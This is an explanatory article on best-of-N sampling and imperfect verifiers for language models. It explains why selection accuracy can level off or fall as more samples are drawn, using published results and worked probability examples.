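# How Wider Search Against an Imperfect Verifier Can Lower Accuracy

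## Sampling many answers and letting a verifier choose

Best-of-N sampling can make a language model's answers more accurate without retraining the model. The model writes N answers to the same problem, a second program called a verifier scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. This is a form of test-time scaling, which means that the extra computation happens when the model answers a question rather than during training. The verifier makes mistakes, and each additional answer is another chance for it to make one. As N grows, accuracy can therefore stop rising or even fall, although the model produces more correct answers.

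Sampling many answers helps because a language model's output is partly random. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore get a problem right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Long solutions are the most likely to go wrong, because an early mistake carries through the rest. OpenAI noted this weakness when it introduced a trained checker for school mathematics, and added that checking a solution is often easier than writing one.

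The paper behind that announcement, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), set the pattern for most later work. The team trained one model, the generator, to write solutions and a separate model, the verifier, to score them. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each test problem, and the system returned the one with the highest score. "Verifier" now also covers anything else that scores, accepts or rejects a candidate answer, including a set of software tests. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions commercial uses of the method, including the "high compute" mode of Anthropic's Claude 4, which relied on best-of-N, and DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode, which filtered its programs through test cases.

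### Coverage and selection accuracy

Users care about selection accuracy, the probability that the submitted answer is correct. Selection accuracy cannot exceed coverage, the probability that at least one of the N candidates is correct, because a selection rule can only choose among those candidates.

If each sampled answer to a problem is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all N samples are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, and coverage for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 0.05, coverage is about 40% with 10 samples and more than 99% with 100.

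Coverage grows more slowly over a whole set of problems because p varies so much between them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, solves problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, on an average of 27% of tries. Ten tries would give 96% coverage if all the problems were equally hard. The measured rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems tested.

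Even so, sampling many answers can greatly improve a weak model's results. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. Coverage, the share of issues with at least one passing fix, rose from 15.9% for a single attempt to 56%, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. However, the benchmark's own tests decided which fixes counted, and a developer facing a new bug seldom already has tests for the repair.

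Sometimes there is little to gain from choosing among sampled answers. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026), Qwen3.6-35B answered each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, five times. All five answers were the same letter for 87.5% of questions, and a perfect selector would have added about three percentage points to the accuracy of the first sample. A weaker model from the same family left even less room for improvement, so the generator's strength alone does not determine how much selection can help.

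Iyengar writes selection accuracy as coverage multiplied by the probability that the system picks a correct candidate when one exists. Drawing more samples reliably raises only coverage. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a related result: a selector with no information about quality beyond the samples themselves cannot beat chance across all the cases the proof considers, however many samples it has. That information has to come from another source, such as running the code, checking a proof or consulting a trained reviewer.

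### Kinds of verifier and their errors

An outcome reward model reads a complete solution and returns one score, roughly the probability that the final answer is right. Its developers usually label the training solutions by the final answer alone, so a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning gets labeled correct, as Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that a verifier much smaller than the generator still worked well, and suspected that it relied on fairly coarse heuristics to separate good solutions from bad.

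A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. Its training labels come from human graders or from an automated procedure that stops after a given step, has the generator finish the solution many times, and counts how often the final answer is right. The automated label measures the chance of finishing correctly, not whether the step is valid. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a diagram of a solution whose second step is wrong but whose final answer is correct. PRMs also transfer poorly between generators. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a PRM on public human labels for solutions by GPT-4 and used it to score solutions by Google's PaLM 2. Even plain best-of-N found bad solutions with high scores, which they attributed to the mismatch between the two generators.

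A judge model is a language model that reads a candidate answer and assesses it. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies the now common form, the generative verifier, which writes out its reasoning and ends with a yes or no. It can follow the argument of a solution, but it can also make the same mistakes as the generator. In Iyengar's figures for eight judge models on 500 MATH problems, a randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. A third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges.

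Unit tests run a program on a list of inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, so they miss errors that appear only on other inputs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe a task that asks for only the positive numbers in a list. One generated program also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers. Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran the reference solutions of CodeContests, a set of programming-competition problems, through the official tests. For 35 of 122 problems, at least one solution listed as correct failed. Similarly, automatic answer checkers in mathematics often recognise only some of the valid answers, according to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025).

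A formal proof checker comes closest to a perfect verifier. The generator writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and the checker confirms every inference. Stroebl and colleagues call it an oracle, because a proof that passes is correct. A checker that runs out of time may reject a correct proof, but drawing more samples can make up for this. However, somebody must first state the problem in the formal language, which is impractical in most domains, and if they translate it badly, a proof that passes will prove the wrong statement.

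### Four ways to arrive at one answer

Best-of-N is the simplest procedure:

1. Sample N answers independently from the generator.
2. Score each one with the verifier.
3. Submit the answer with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

Resampling until acceptance, also called rejection sampling, never compares candidates with each other. Each one passes or fails on its own:

1. Fix a rule for acceptance, such as "all tests pass" or "score of at least 0.8".
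2. Sample one answer and check it.
3. If the verifier accepts it, submit it and stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

In practice, the user limits the number of attempts, and the system gives no answer if none of them passes. Dorner and colleagues note that the method is inconvenient because the user controls the number of samples only indirectly, through the strictness of the rule, and because the work is hard to run in parallel.

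Step-level beam search brings the verifier in earlier, while the solutions are still incomplete. It needs a verifier that can score a partial solution, normally a PRM. Snell and colleagues run it with N partial solutions, or beams, and a width M:

1. Sample N candidates for the first step of the solution.
2. Score each partial solution with the PRM.
3. Keep the N/M with the highest scores and discard the rest.
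4. Sample M next steps for each survivor, which restores the number to N.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the solutions are complete or the search has run 40 rounds, then choose among the final candidates.

With N = 16 and M = 4, each round keeps four partial solutions and extends each in four ways. If a step gets a low score, the search drops every solution that could have continued from it. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) warn in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that seemingly harmless errors in individual scores can build up over the steps into outright failure.

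Majority voting needs no verifier. The system samples N answers and submits the most common one. This works when the generator's correct answers agree and its wrong answers differ from one another, but it fails when one wrong answer is more common than the correct one. In that case, more samples make the wrong answer more certain to win. Voting also needs answers that a program can count, such as a number or an option letter. If a question has many valid answers, the correct votes can split among them. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) compares voting with selection by a rule-based verifier on questions about cause and effect. Voting reached 55.6% and the verifier 58.3%, a modest gain that came mostly from one of the two question types.

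### Error rates and precision

A verifier that accepts or rejects candidates has a true positive rate, τ, which is the probability that it accepts a correct candidate, and a false positive rate, f, which is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Suppose a hard problem has p = 10%, the verifier has τ = 90% and f = 5%, and we sample 1,000 answers.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
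|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong answers | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

In the table, 90 of the 135 accepted answers are correct, or 67%, even though the verifier's false positive rate is 5%. That rate applies to the wrong answers, and there are nine times as many of those as correct ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct, called the precision, equals τp / (τp + f(1 − p)), so it depends on the problem as much as on the verifier. With the same τ and f, precision is 95% on a problem that the generator solves half the time and 15% on one that it solves once in a hundred tries. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that the share of accepted answers that are wrong is higher for problems that yield a passing answer only after many attempts.

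Confusing the two shares can make findings look contradictory. Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce more false positives, measured as the share of passing programs that are wrong. Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass and finds the opposite order on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks: 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for the much stronger GPT-4o. Both findings can hold if the strong model is right far more often. Suppose it is right 85% of the time, the weak one is right 10% of the time, and the tests never reject a correct program. At Iyengar's pass rates, about 5% of the strong model's passing programs are then wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's.

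Most learned verifiers return a score, and the user chooses the threshold for acceptance. A stricter threshold lowers both τ and f. In the example, it might lower τ to 60% and f to 1%. Precision then rises to 87%, and the average wait for an accepted answer grows from about 7 samples to about 14. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a given problem, this curve and p together determine the accuracy of both best-of-N and resampling until acceptance.

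Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer and has no threshold, so the average precision over all accepted answers can mislead. Its accuracy depends on local precision, the share of candidates at a given score that are correct. Suppose 10 of the 135 accepted answers score above 0.99 and 4 of those 10 are wrong. Local precision at the top is then 60%, below the 67% for all accepted answers, and a large N makes the system choose from that top group.

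### Accuracy that falls, levels off or lags behind coverage

Reports that a verifier "does not scale" can mean three different things.

Accuracy can fall in absolute terms. Suppose a correct answer scores highest among ten candidates, but an eleventh candidate is wrong and scores higher still. The system then submits the wrong answer. If this happens more often than a correct answer displaces a wrong one, a larger N lowers accuracy even if compute is unlimited. Cobbe and colleagues saw such a decline beyond 400 samples per problem. Resampling until the verifier accepts an answer is different, because the system submits the first accepted answer. Iyengar shows that, on any given problem, allowing more attempts never lowers the probability of submitting a correct answer. Stroebl and colleagues do draw curves that bend downward for resampling, but they plot a reward that subtracts a penalty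 for each wrong program submitted and gives zero for no answer, so the curves can fall while accuracy holds steady.

Accuracy can also level off. Brown and colleagues sampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems and chose answers by voting or with a reward model. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the largest accuracy gain from any of their selection methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. That gain amounts to about one problem, and 128 problems are too few to distinguish a plateau from a very slow rise. The extra samples barely improved accuracy, but they did not visibly lower it.

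The mildest case is accuracy that still rises but lags further behind coverage. The verifier in the table produces it when the user resamples until acceptance with a limit on attempts. With a limit of 5, some answer passes 52% of the time and 67% of those are right, so selection accuracy is 34% against a coverage of 41%. With a limit of 20 the figures are 63% and 88%. The gap has grown from 7 points to 25, and yet the additional attempts nearly doubled the share of correct submissions. (This particular curve flattens later, at the 67% precision.)

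Coverage cannot fall as N grows, so while it is still rising, the gap between coverage and selection accuracy can widen whether selection accuracy is rising, flat or falling. Telling these cases apart requires measuring selection accuracy at several values of N. If accuracy falls, the remedy is to use fewer samples or a different selection rule. If it levels off, the remedy is a better verifier, or at least using the computation elsewhere. If it is still rising, more samples are worthwhile as long as they don't take too much computation.

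## Measured curves that rise and then fall

### A verifier for school mathematics

Cobbe and colleagues reported in 2021 that accuracy declined beyond 400 samples. They ran their tests on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that they hired people to write, each taking two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. They trained their models on about 7,500 of the problems and kept 1,000 for testing. The generator and the verifier were both versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. The curve that shows the decline is for the smaller size, with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

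They trained the verifier in three steps:

1. Train the generator further on the 7,500 problems and their written solutions for two epochs, or passes through the data.
2. Have the generator write 100 solutions to each of those problems, and label each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer.
3. Train a second model of the same size, the verifier, on the labeled solutions for one epoch.

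This gave the verifier about 750,000 labeled solutions to learn from. The team deliberately trained the generator for only two epochs. With more epochs, its accuracy on a single guess kept improving, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the drop to overconfidence, which led the overtrained generator to explore fewer different solutions.

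The verifier outputs a score after every token of a solution, although every token has the same training label. Cobbe and colleagues also tried a verifier that scored only the finished solution. It learned faster at first but soon began to overfit, matching its training examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. They guess that scoring every token encourages the model to assess the reasoning throughout, whereas the other version could memorise the correct answers.

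With 100 samples per test problem, the 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter generator that answered once. When the team varied the number of samples, accuracy rose up to 400 samples per problem and then fell. The paper plots these accuracies but doesn't give the numbers. With 1,000 test problems, each point on the curve has a standard error of roughly 1.5 percentage points, so the peak at 400 is approximate. The team used 100 samples in most other experiments because that captured most of the gain with relatively little computation.

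Cobbe and colleagues wrote that the decline "suggests" a growing risk of finding adversarial solutions, meaning wrong answers that the verifier scores highly, but they did not test this. Accuracy falls whenever wrong answers replace correct ones as the top-scoring answer more often than the reverse, and those wrong answers need not be adversarial in any stronger sense. The generator never receives the verifier's scores, so it cannot target the verifier's weaknesses. The winning wrong answers might share some feature that the verifier overrates, or they might be ordinary mistakes that happened to score highly. Rescoring them with a second, separately trained verifier would help distinguish these cases, since accidental high scores should mostly disappear.

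The verifier had also trained on only 100 solutions per problem. A search over 400 or more reaches solutions that are rarer than most of those the verifier trained on, which may be why accuracy began to fall where it did.

### How to compute a best-of-N curve

The obvious way to measure accuracy at a given N is to sample N answers, check the one with the highest score, and average the results over several repetitions. According to *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), Cobbe and colleagues used this method, which takes a lot of computation and gives results that vary widely between repetitions. *V-STaR* instead samples one large pool of answers, scores them all, and calculates the exact average accuracy of the top-scoring answer across all possible subsets of size N.

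Suppose the pool has m answers, ranked from the highest score to the lowest. The answer at rank i wins a subset if the subset contains it and none of the answers ranked above it. The other N − 1 members must then come from the m − i answers ranked below it. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, the answer at rank i wins C(m − i, N − 1) of the C(m, N) possible subsets. Selection accuracy is the share of subsets that a correct answer wins:

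accuracy at N = [sum of C(m − i, N − 1) over the ranks i that hold a correct answer] / C(m, N)

Take a pool of five in which the second- and third-ranked answers are correct and the other three are wrong.

| N | Subsets | Won by rank 1 (wrong) | Rank 2 (correct) | Rank 3 (correct) | Rank 4 (wrong) | Rank 5 (wrong) | Selection accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 40% |
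| 2 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 90% |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 100% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

With two samples, for example, the higher-scoring answer is correct in 3 + 2 = 5 of the 10 pairs. The verifier here is better than chance, since it ranks the correct answer higher in four of the six pairings of a correct answer with a wrong one. Selection accuracy still rises only once, then falls to zero, because one wrong answer has the highest score and larger subsets are more likely to include it. A curve for a whole dataset averages this calculation over all the problems.

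Estimates become unreliable as N approaches the pool size, m. At N = m there is only one subset, so whether a problem counts as solved depends on a single answer. Estimates become unreliable well before that point. With a pool of 1,000 and N = 500, the highest-scored answer determines the result for half of all subsets, and the top three together determine it for about seven-eighths. If the generator had produced a different pool, those three might have been different. Hosseini and colleagues describe their formula as having no variance, but this holds only for a fixed pool, because the formula removes the variance from drawing subsets but not from drawing the pool. The remedy is to use a pool several times larger than the largest N on the curve and enough problems to average over.

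Brown and colleagues drew 100 random subsets at each N from 10,000 samples per problem and plotted the mean and the spread. At N = 10,000 every subset is the entire pool, so the spread is zero however uncertain the result is. They report 41.41% at that N for the method that gained most. That is 53 of 128 problems, and each of the 53 depends on one selection from one pool.

The formula also requires every answer in a pool to have a different score. A judge that only answers yes or no produces many ties, so the calculation has to average over the ways of breaking them. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) still used the formula a year later.

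### Reward models trained on human preferences

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) report more recent declining curves in *From Curiosity to Caution*, which proposes a penalty on unfamiliar answers and uses ordinary best-of-N as the baseline. The generator was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The verifier was a reward model trained on OASST (OpenAssistant Conversations), a public collection of human-ranked chat replies. The researchers ran best-of-N three times at values of N from 1 to 512 and counted an answer as right only if it matched the known solution.

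On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. It fell from a peak of 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, which contains 500 competition problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, which contains difficult reasoning tasks that are mostly not mathematical. The paper gives the peak and final values for each dataset as numbers, but shows the N at which each peak occurred only on a graph. Accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell with the other reward models tested, and two newer models of similar size, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, did worse than the OASST model.

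The GSM8K decline is too large to be noise. The measured peak is probably slightly too high because it is the highest of several noisy measurements, but the 95% intervals are only ±1.2 points at the peak and ±0.3 at the final value. A separate experiment in the same paper gave 78.9% and 71.2%. The MATH-500 result is weaker, because a fall of 3.0 points is about 15 problems out of 500 and the interval for the final value is ±1 point.

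The declines that Yu and colleagues measured are evidence about a general-purpose reward model applied to mathematics, which is common practice, but weaker evidence about verifiers built for the task. The verifier they used learned from people's rankings of chat replies, most of which contain no mathematics, and people who rank such replies reward helpfulness, clear layout and confident explanation as well as correctness. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier on school mathematics problems with answers labelled right or wrong.

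Yu and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with a problem in which Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The difference between Raymond and David is 100 pounds. One sampled solution, written as a numbered list of steps, mistakenly halved David's amount and answered 50, but the reward model ranked it first of 1,000 samples. On a different question, it ranked a short, correct solution in the requested format 976th of 1,000. Yu and colleagues conclude that the reward model rewards length as if it were quality, and that this does more damage at large N because more elaborate answers turn up. Two examples cannot show how often this happens.

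The very low accuracies on MATH-500 are a reason for caution about the size of the effect there. The system solved at most 11.5% of the problems, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older and larger model, averages 27% with single samples on the 128 MATH problems that Iyengar analysed. One possible reason is formatting. The prompt in the laundry example specifies a number after a row of hash marks, and a checker that expects this format would mark a correct answer in any other form as wrong. The first-ranked laundry solution also broke the format. Formatting may be a problem on BIG-Bench Hard too, because many of its tasks are yes/no or multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score far higher than 1.7%. If the reward model gives higher scores to chat-style answers that ignore the requested format, then part of the drop in accuracy as N grows comes from answers the checker can't read. Those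 answers would still count as wrong under the benchmark's rules, but better answer extraction might recover some of the lost accuracy.

Reward models can also lose accuracy at much smaller N. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) compared reward models on up to 32 samples per prompt from four generators, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using prompts from five benchmarks. The curves looked respectable when averaged over all five benchmarks, but on MBPP-Plus, a set of short Python programming tasks, many of the reward models got worse as the number of samples grew. The accuracies are not estimates for the full benchmarks, because the team discarded prompts that the generator almost always got right or almost always got wrong, with exceptions for benchmarks that had few suitable prompts.

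They also gave each reward model pairs of responses, one correct and one incorrect, and measured how often it scored the correct one higher. If a reward model does this with probability a, then on a problem that the generator solves with probability p, choosing the higher-scored of two samples gives an accuracy of p² + 2p(1 − p)a. This exceeds the single-sample accuracy p only if a is greater than one half. On MBPP-Plus, internLM2-7B-Reward picked the correct program 44% of the time, so its best-of-N curve should start falling at the second sample. The best reward model there, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, picked the correct program 74% of the time.

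A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which judging by its name prefers longer responses, chose the correct program in only 31% of the MBPP-Plus pairs, compared with 48% to 52% on the other four benchmarks. The longer of two answers was therefore usually the wrong one on these programming tasks. Even a mild preference for length in a reward model would do harm there, but hardly any on the mathematics or science questions. This fits the laundry example only loosely, since neither longer nor shorter length predicted correctness well on MATH.

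Reward model researchers call this kind of decline over-optimization, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted scaling laws to it in 2023.

### Curves that level off

Not every imperfect verifier produces a decline. Brown and colleagues, whose largest gain between 100 and 10,000 samples was less than one percentage point, tried three ways of choosing among the same samples:

- a majority vote over final answers;
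- best-of-N with ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a general-purpose reward model that scored well on a public test of reasoning;
- a vote in which each answer counts in proportion to its ArmoRM score.

They ran all three on GSM8K and MATH, with Llama-3 generators of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each curve rose at first and then flattened at around 100 samples, while coverage kept rising past 95%. In Iyengar's analysis of the same release, majority-vote accuracy on MATH also levels off, near 43%.

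Majority-vote accuracy must level off at the share of problems on which the generator's most frequent answer is right. Best-of-N can keep changing its selection indefinitely, because a new sample can always score higher than the current winner. The flat ArmoRM curve therefore means that later winners replaced wrong answers with correct ones about as often as the reverse.

The team also checked whether the generator's rare correct answers came from valid reasoning, because even a better verifier could not pick out lucky guesses by reading the nonsensical arguments that preceded them. They read 105 solutions with correct final answers from the 8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, and over 90% contained valid reasoning. Five of the problems were ones the model solved at most 10% of the time. Of the 15 solutions they read for those five, 11 were valid, one was not, and the other three belonged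 to a problem whose official answer was wrong. They read only solutions with correct answers, though, and a verifier must also reject wrong solutions that look equally sensible.

Hosseini and colleagues found that a verifier's training method affects how many samples it can usefully choose from. Their generator was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model that they trained in several rounds on its own correct solutions. They trained the verifier with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs containing a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, which adjusts the model to give the correct one a higher probability. On GSM8K, best-of-N accuracy with this verifier improved up to about 16 samples and then stayed level up to 64, the largest N they computed from a pool of 128.

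Hosseini and colleagues compared their verifier with an outcome reward model in the style of Cobbe and colleagues, trained on the same data as a single-round version of their verifier. On GSM8K, the outcome reward model stopped searching effectively beyond 4 samples, whereas Cobbe and colleagues had seen gains from a similar verifier up to 400. The two studies used different generators and training. Hosseini and colleagues used LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, and they suspect that full training would have given larger gains. The comparison supports a claim about two verifiers under one budget, but it doesn't establish 4 samples as a general limit for outcome reward models.

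When Hosseini and colleagues used a larger pool of 1,000 samples per problem, their DPO verifier kept its advantage over majority voting, but the advantage began to shrink slightly above 64 samples. They liken this to the decline Cobbe and colleagues saw. The comparison is loose, because the gap can shrink when majority voting improves while the verifier's accuracy stays level.

The same verifier can also do well on one subject and badly on another. Iyengar reports results on samples from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for Weaver, a score that combines many judge models and reward models. Choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500 for N from 4 to 64. On GPQA's science questions it gave about 43%, below the 46–49% from accepting or rejecting answers with a single judge call.

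### The curves side by side

Frick and colleagues summarise a curve partly by its highest accuracy at any N and its accuracy at the largest N tested. The difference is the accuracy a user loses by sampling up to that largest N, and it depends on where the experiment stopped. If Cobbe and colleagues had stopped at 64 samples, as several later experiments did, their curve would have counted as still rising. The table gives accuracies where the papers print them.

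| Verifier | Generator | Dataset | Range of N | Peak | End value | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome verifier, 6B (Cobbe and colleagues) | GPT-3 6B, trained on GSM8K | GSM8K | Beyond 400 | At N = 400 | Below the peak | Fell |
| OASST reward model (Yu and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GSM8K | 1–512 | 79.3% | 71.5% | Fell |
| OASST reward model | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 1–512 | 11.5% | 8.5% | Fell |
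| OASST reward model | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | BIG-Bench Hard | 1–512 | 17.3% | 1.7% | Fell |
| Many reward models (Frick and colleagues) | Four models | MBPP-Plus | 1–32 | Before N = 32 | Below the peak | Fell |
| ArmoRM and two kinds of vote (Brown and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 1–10,000 | Not printed | 41.41% for the method that gained most | Levelled off near N = 100 |
| DPO verifier (Hosseini and colleagues) | LLaMA 2 7B, trained on GSM8K | GSM8K | 1–64 | From N = 16 | Same as the peak | Levelled off |
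| Outcome reward model (Hosseini and colleagues) | LLaMA 2 7B, trained on GSM8K | GSM8K | 1–64 | Near N = 4 | Little or no gain after N = 4 | Levelled off |
| Weaver score (Iyengar) | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 4–64 | 93% | 93% | Still rising |

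## Why the highest-scored answer becomes more likely to be wrong

Whether best-of-N accuracy falls or levels off as N grows depends on local precision, the share of answers at a given score that are correct. The highest score rises with N, so a larger search can lower accuracy if answers near the top of the scale are correct less often than answers slightly below them.

### Accuracy as local precision at the maximum score

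Take one problem and suppose that the generator's samples are independent and each is correct with probability p. Let g_c(y) be the density of the score y among correct candidates, meaning how common scores close to y are, and let g_w(y) be the density among wrong candidates. Among all candidates, the density of scores near y is

h(y) = p · g_c(y) + (1 − p) · g_w(y)

and the local precision at y is the correct part of that total:

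η(y) = p · g_c(y) / h(y)

The maximum of N scores equals y when one candidate scores y and the other N − 1 score lower. If H(y) is the probability that a candidate scores at most y, the maximum has density N · h(y) · H(y)^(N − 1). The candidate with that maximum is correct with probability η(y), because the scores of the other samples carry no information about it. Averaging η(y) over all the possible maxima gives the selection accuracy, P_N:

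P_N = ∫ η(y) · N · h(y) · H(y)^(N − 1) dy = N · p · ∫ g_c(y) · H(y)^(N − 1) dy

Iyengar states the right-hand form as a proposition and uses the left-hand form to prove what happens at large N. In the right-hand form, N · p is the expected number of correct candidates, and the integral is the probability that a given correct candidate outscores the other N − 1 candidates.

This version assumes that no two candidates tie. Many verifiers give only a few distinct scores, and Iyengar's second formula handles these by sorting scores into ordered bins. Let R_b be the probability that a candidate scores in bin b or below. All N candidates land in bin b or below with probability R_b^N, and all of them land below bin b with probability R_{b−1}^N. The difference is the probability that b is the highest bin with any candidate in it. If the system breaks ties at random, then

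P_N = sum over bins b of (R_b^N − R_{b−1}^N) × (precision of bin b)

with R = 0 below the lowest bin. The subset-counting method that Hosseini and colleagues applied to a finite pool of answers estimates the same quantity.

As N grows, R_b^N shrinks to zero for every bin except the top one, so accuracy approaches the precision of the top bin. With continuous scores, accuracy approaches the limit of local precision as the score nears the top of the scale, if that limit exists. Resampling until the verifier accepts an answer has a different limit, the average precision of all the answers it accepts.

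Iyengar treats which ceiling is higher as an empirical question. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real software bugs, a judge model scored patches written by a coding agent. With 2 to 16 attempts, submitting the highest-scoring patch beat every acceptance threshold tested. The Weaver results on GPQA were the opposite.

Both formulas require independent candidates. Iyengar warns that duplicated or nearly duplicated answers may bias the predictions, especially at large N.

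### An example with three score bins

Suppose that p is 0.3 and that the verifier sorts candidates into three bins. The numbers are invented.

| Score bin | Correct | Wrong | All candidates | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.25% | 20% |
| Middle | 20% | 10% | 30% | 66.7% |
| Bottom | 9.95% | 59.8% | 69.75% | 14.3% |

R is 0.6975 for the bottom bin, 0.9975 for the middle bin and 1 for the top bin, so

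P_N = 0.143 × 0.6975^N + 0.667 × (0.9975^N − 0.6975^N) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.9975^N)

| N | Winner from bottom bin | Winner from middle bin | Winner from top bin | Selection accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.8% | 30.0% | 0.25% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 48.7% | 50.9% | 0.5% | 40.9% | 51.0% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 82.2% | 1.2% | 57.4% | 83.2% |
| 14 | 0.6% | 95.9% | 3.4% | 64.7% | 99.3% |
| 100 | about 0% | 77.9% | 22.1% | 56.3% | about 100% |
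| 400 | about 0% | 36.7% | 63.3% | 37.1% | about 100% |
| 1,000 | about 0% | 8.2% | 91.8% | 23.8% | about 100% |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20.0% | 100% |

Accuracy more than doubles between 1 and 14 samples, because the system soon finds a middle-bin candidate and stops submitting answers from the bottom bin. By then coverage is over 99%, so further samples barely raise the chance that any candidate is correct. But they keep raising the chance of drawing a candidate from the top bin, where four in five answers are wrong.

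The system picks a candidate from the top bin over any number of candidates below it, even though the top bin holds only 0.25% of samples. With 400 samples, there are on average about 120 middle-bin candidates, of which 80 are correct. There is also a 63% chance of at least one top-bin candidate, in which case the system passes over all the correct answers in the middle bin.

An ordinary pairwise test of this verifier would probably not reveal the problem. Given one correct and one wrong answer, the verifier scores the correct one higher 76% of the time, counting ties as half. The top bin barely affects that figure because so few candidates land there. If we swap the bin's two entries, so that its correct answers make up 0.20% of all candidates and its wrong answers 0.05%, the pairwise figure hardly changes, but best-of-N accuracy climbs towards 80% as N grows and never falls.

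### When accuracy cannot fall

If local precision never falls as the score rises, selection accuracy never falls as N grows. Adding one more candidate to the N already drawn either raises the maximum score or leaves it unchanged, so local precision at the maximum cannot fall. Selection accuracy is the average of this precision over all possible draws, so it cannot fall either.

Accuracy can therefore decline only if local precision falls somewhere as the score rises. A dip among middling scores may not lower accuracy if the highest scores are reliable and common enough. But if local precision at the top is lower than the accuracy reached at some N, accuracy must eventually fall. If local precision at the top is lower than p, a large enough search does worse than a single sample, as in the three-bin example.

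A verifier can be very noisy without ever causing accuracy to decline. Suppose it gives each correct answer a score of 1 and each wrong answer a score of 0, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio g_c(y) / g_w(y) is then e^(y − 0.5), which rises without limit as y increases. With p = 0.3, local precision is 21% at a score of 0, 84% at 3 and 93% at 4. Best-of-N accuracy climbs towards 100% as N grows, but slowly, because very high scores are rare.

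In this case the winning score exaggerates the winner's quality more as N grows, since the winner tends to be a candidate whose score noise happened to raise. The submitted answer is still more likely to be correct than it was at smaller N. More samples give the verifier more chances to make a mistake, but they also give correct answers more chances to score highly, so the added chances for mistakes aren't enough to explain a decline in accuracy.

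### What could make the highest scores unreliable

The Gaussian result depends on the shape of the noise. A Cauchy distribution is also bell-shaped but produces extreme values far more often. If the noise follows this distribution, with the same p and the same true scores of 1 and 0, local precision peaks at 53% and then drops back towards 30% as the score increases. This happens because an extreme score reflects extreme noise and is almost equally likely for a correct and a wrong answer. As N grows, best-of-N accuracy rises at first and eventually returns to that of a single sample.

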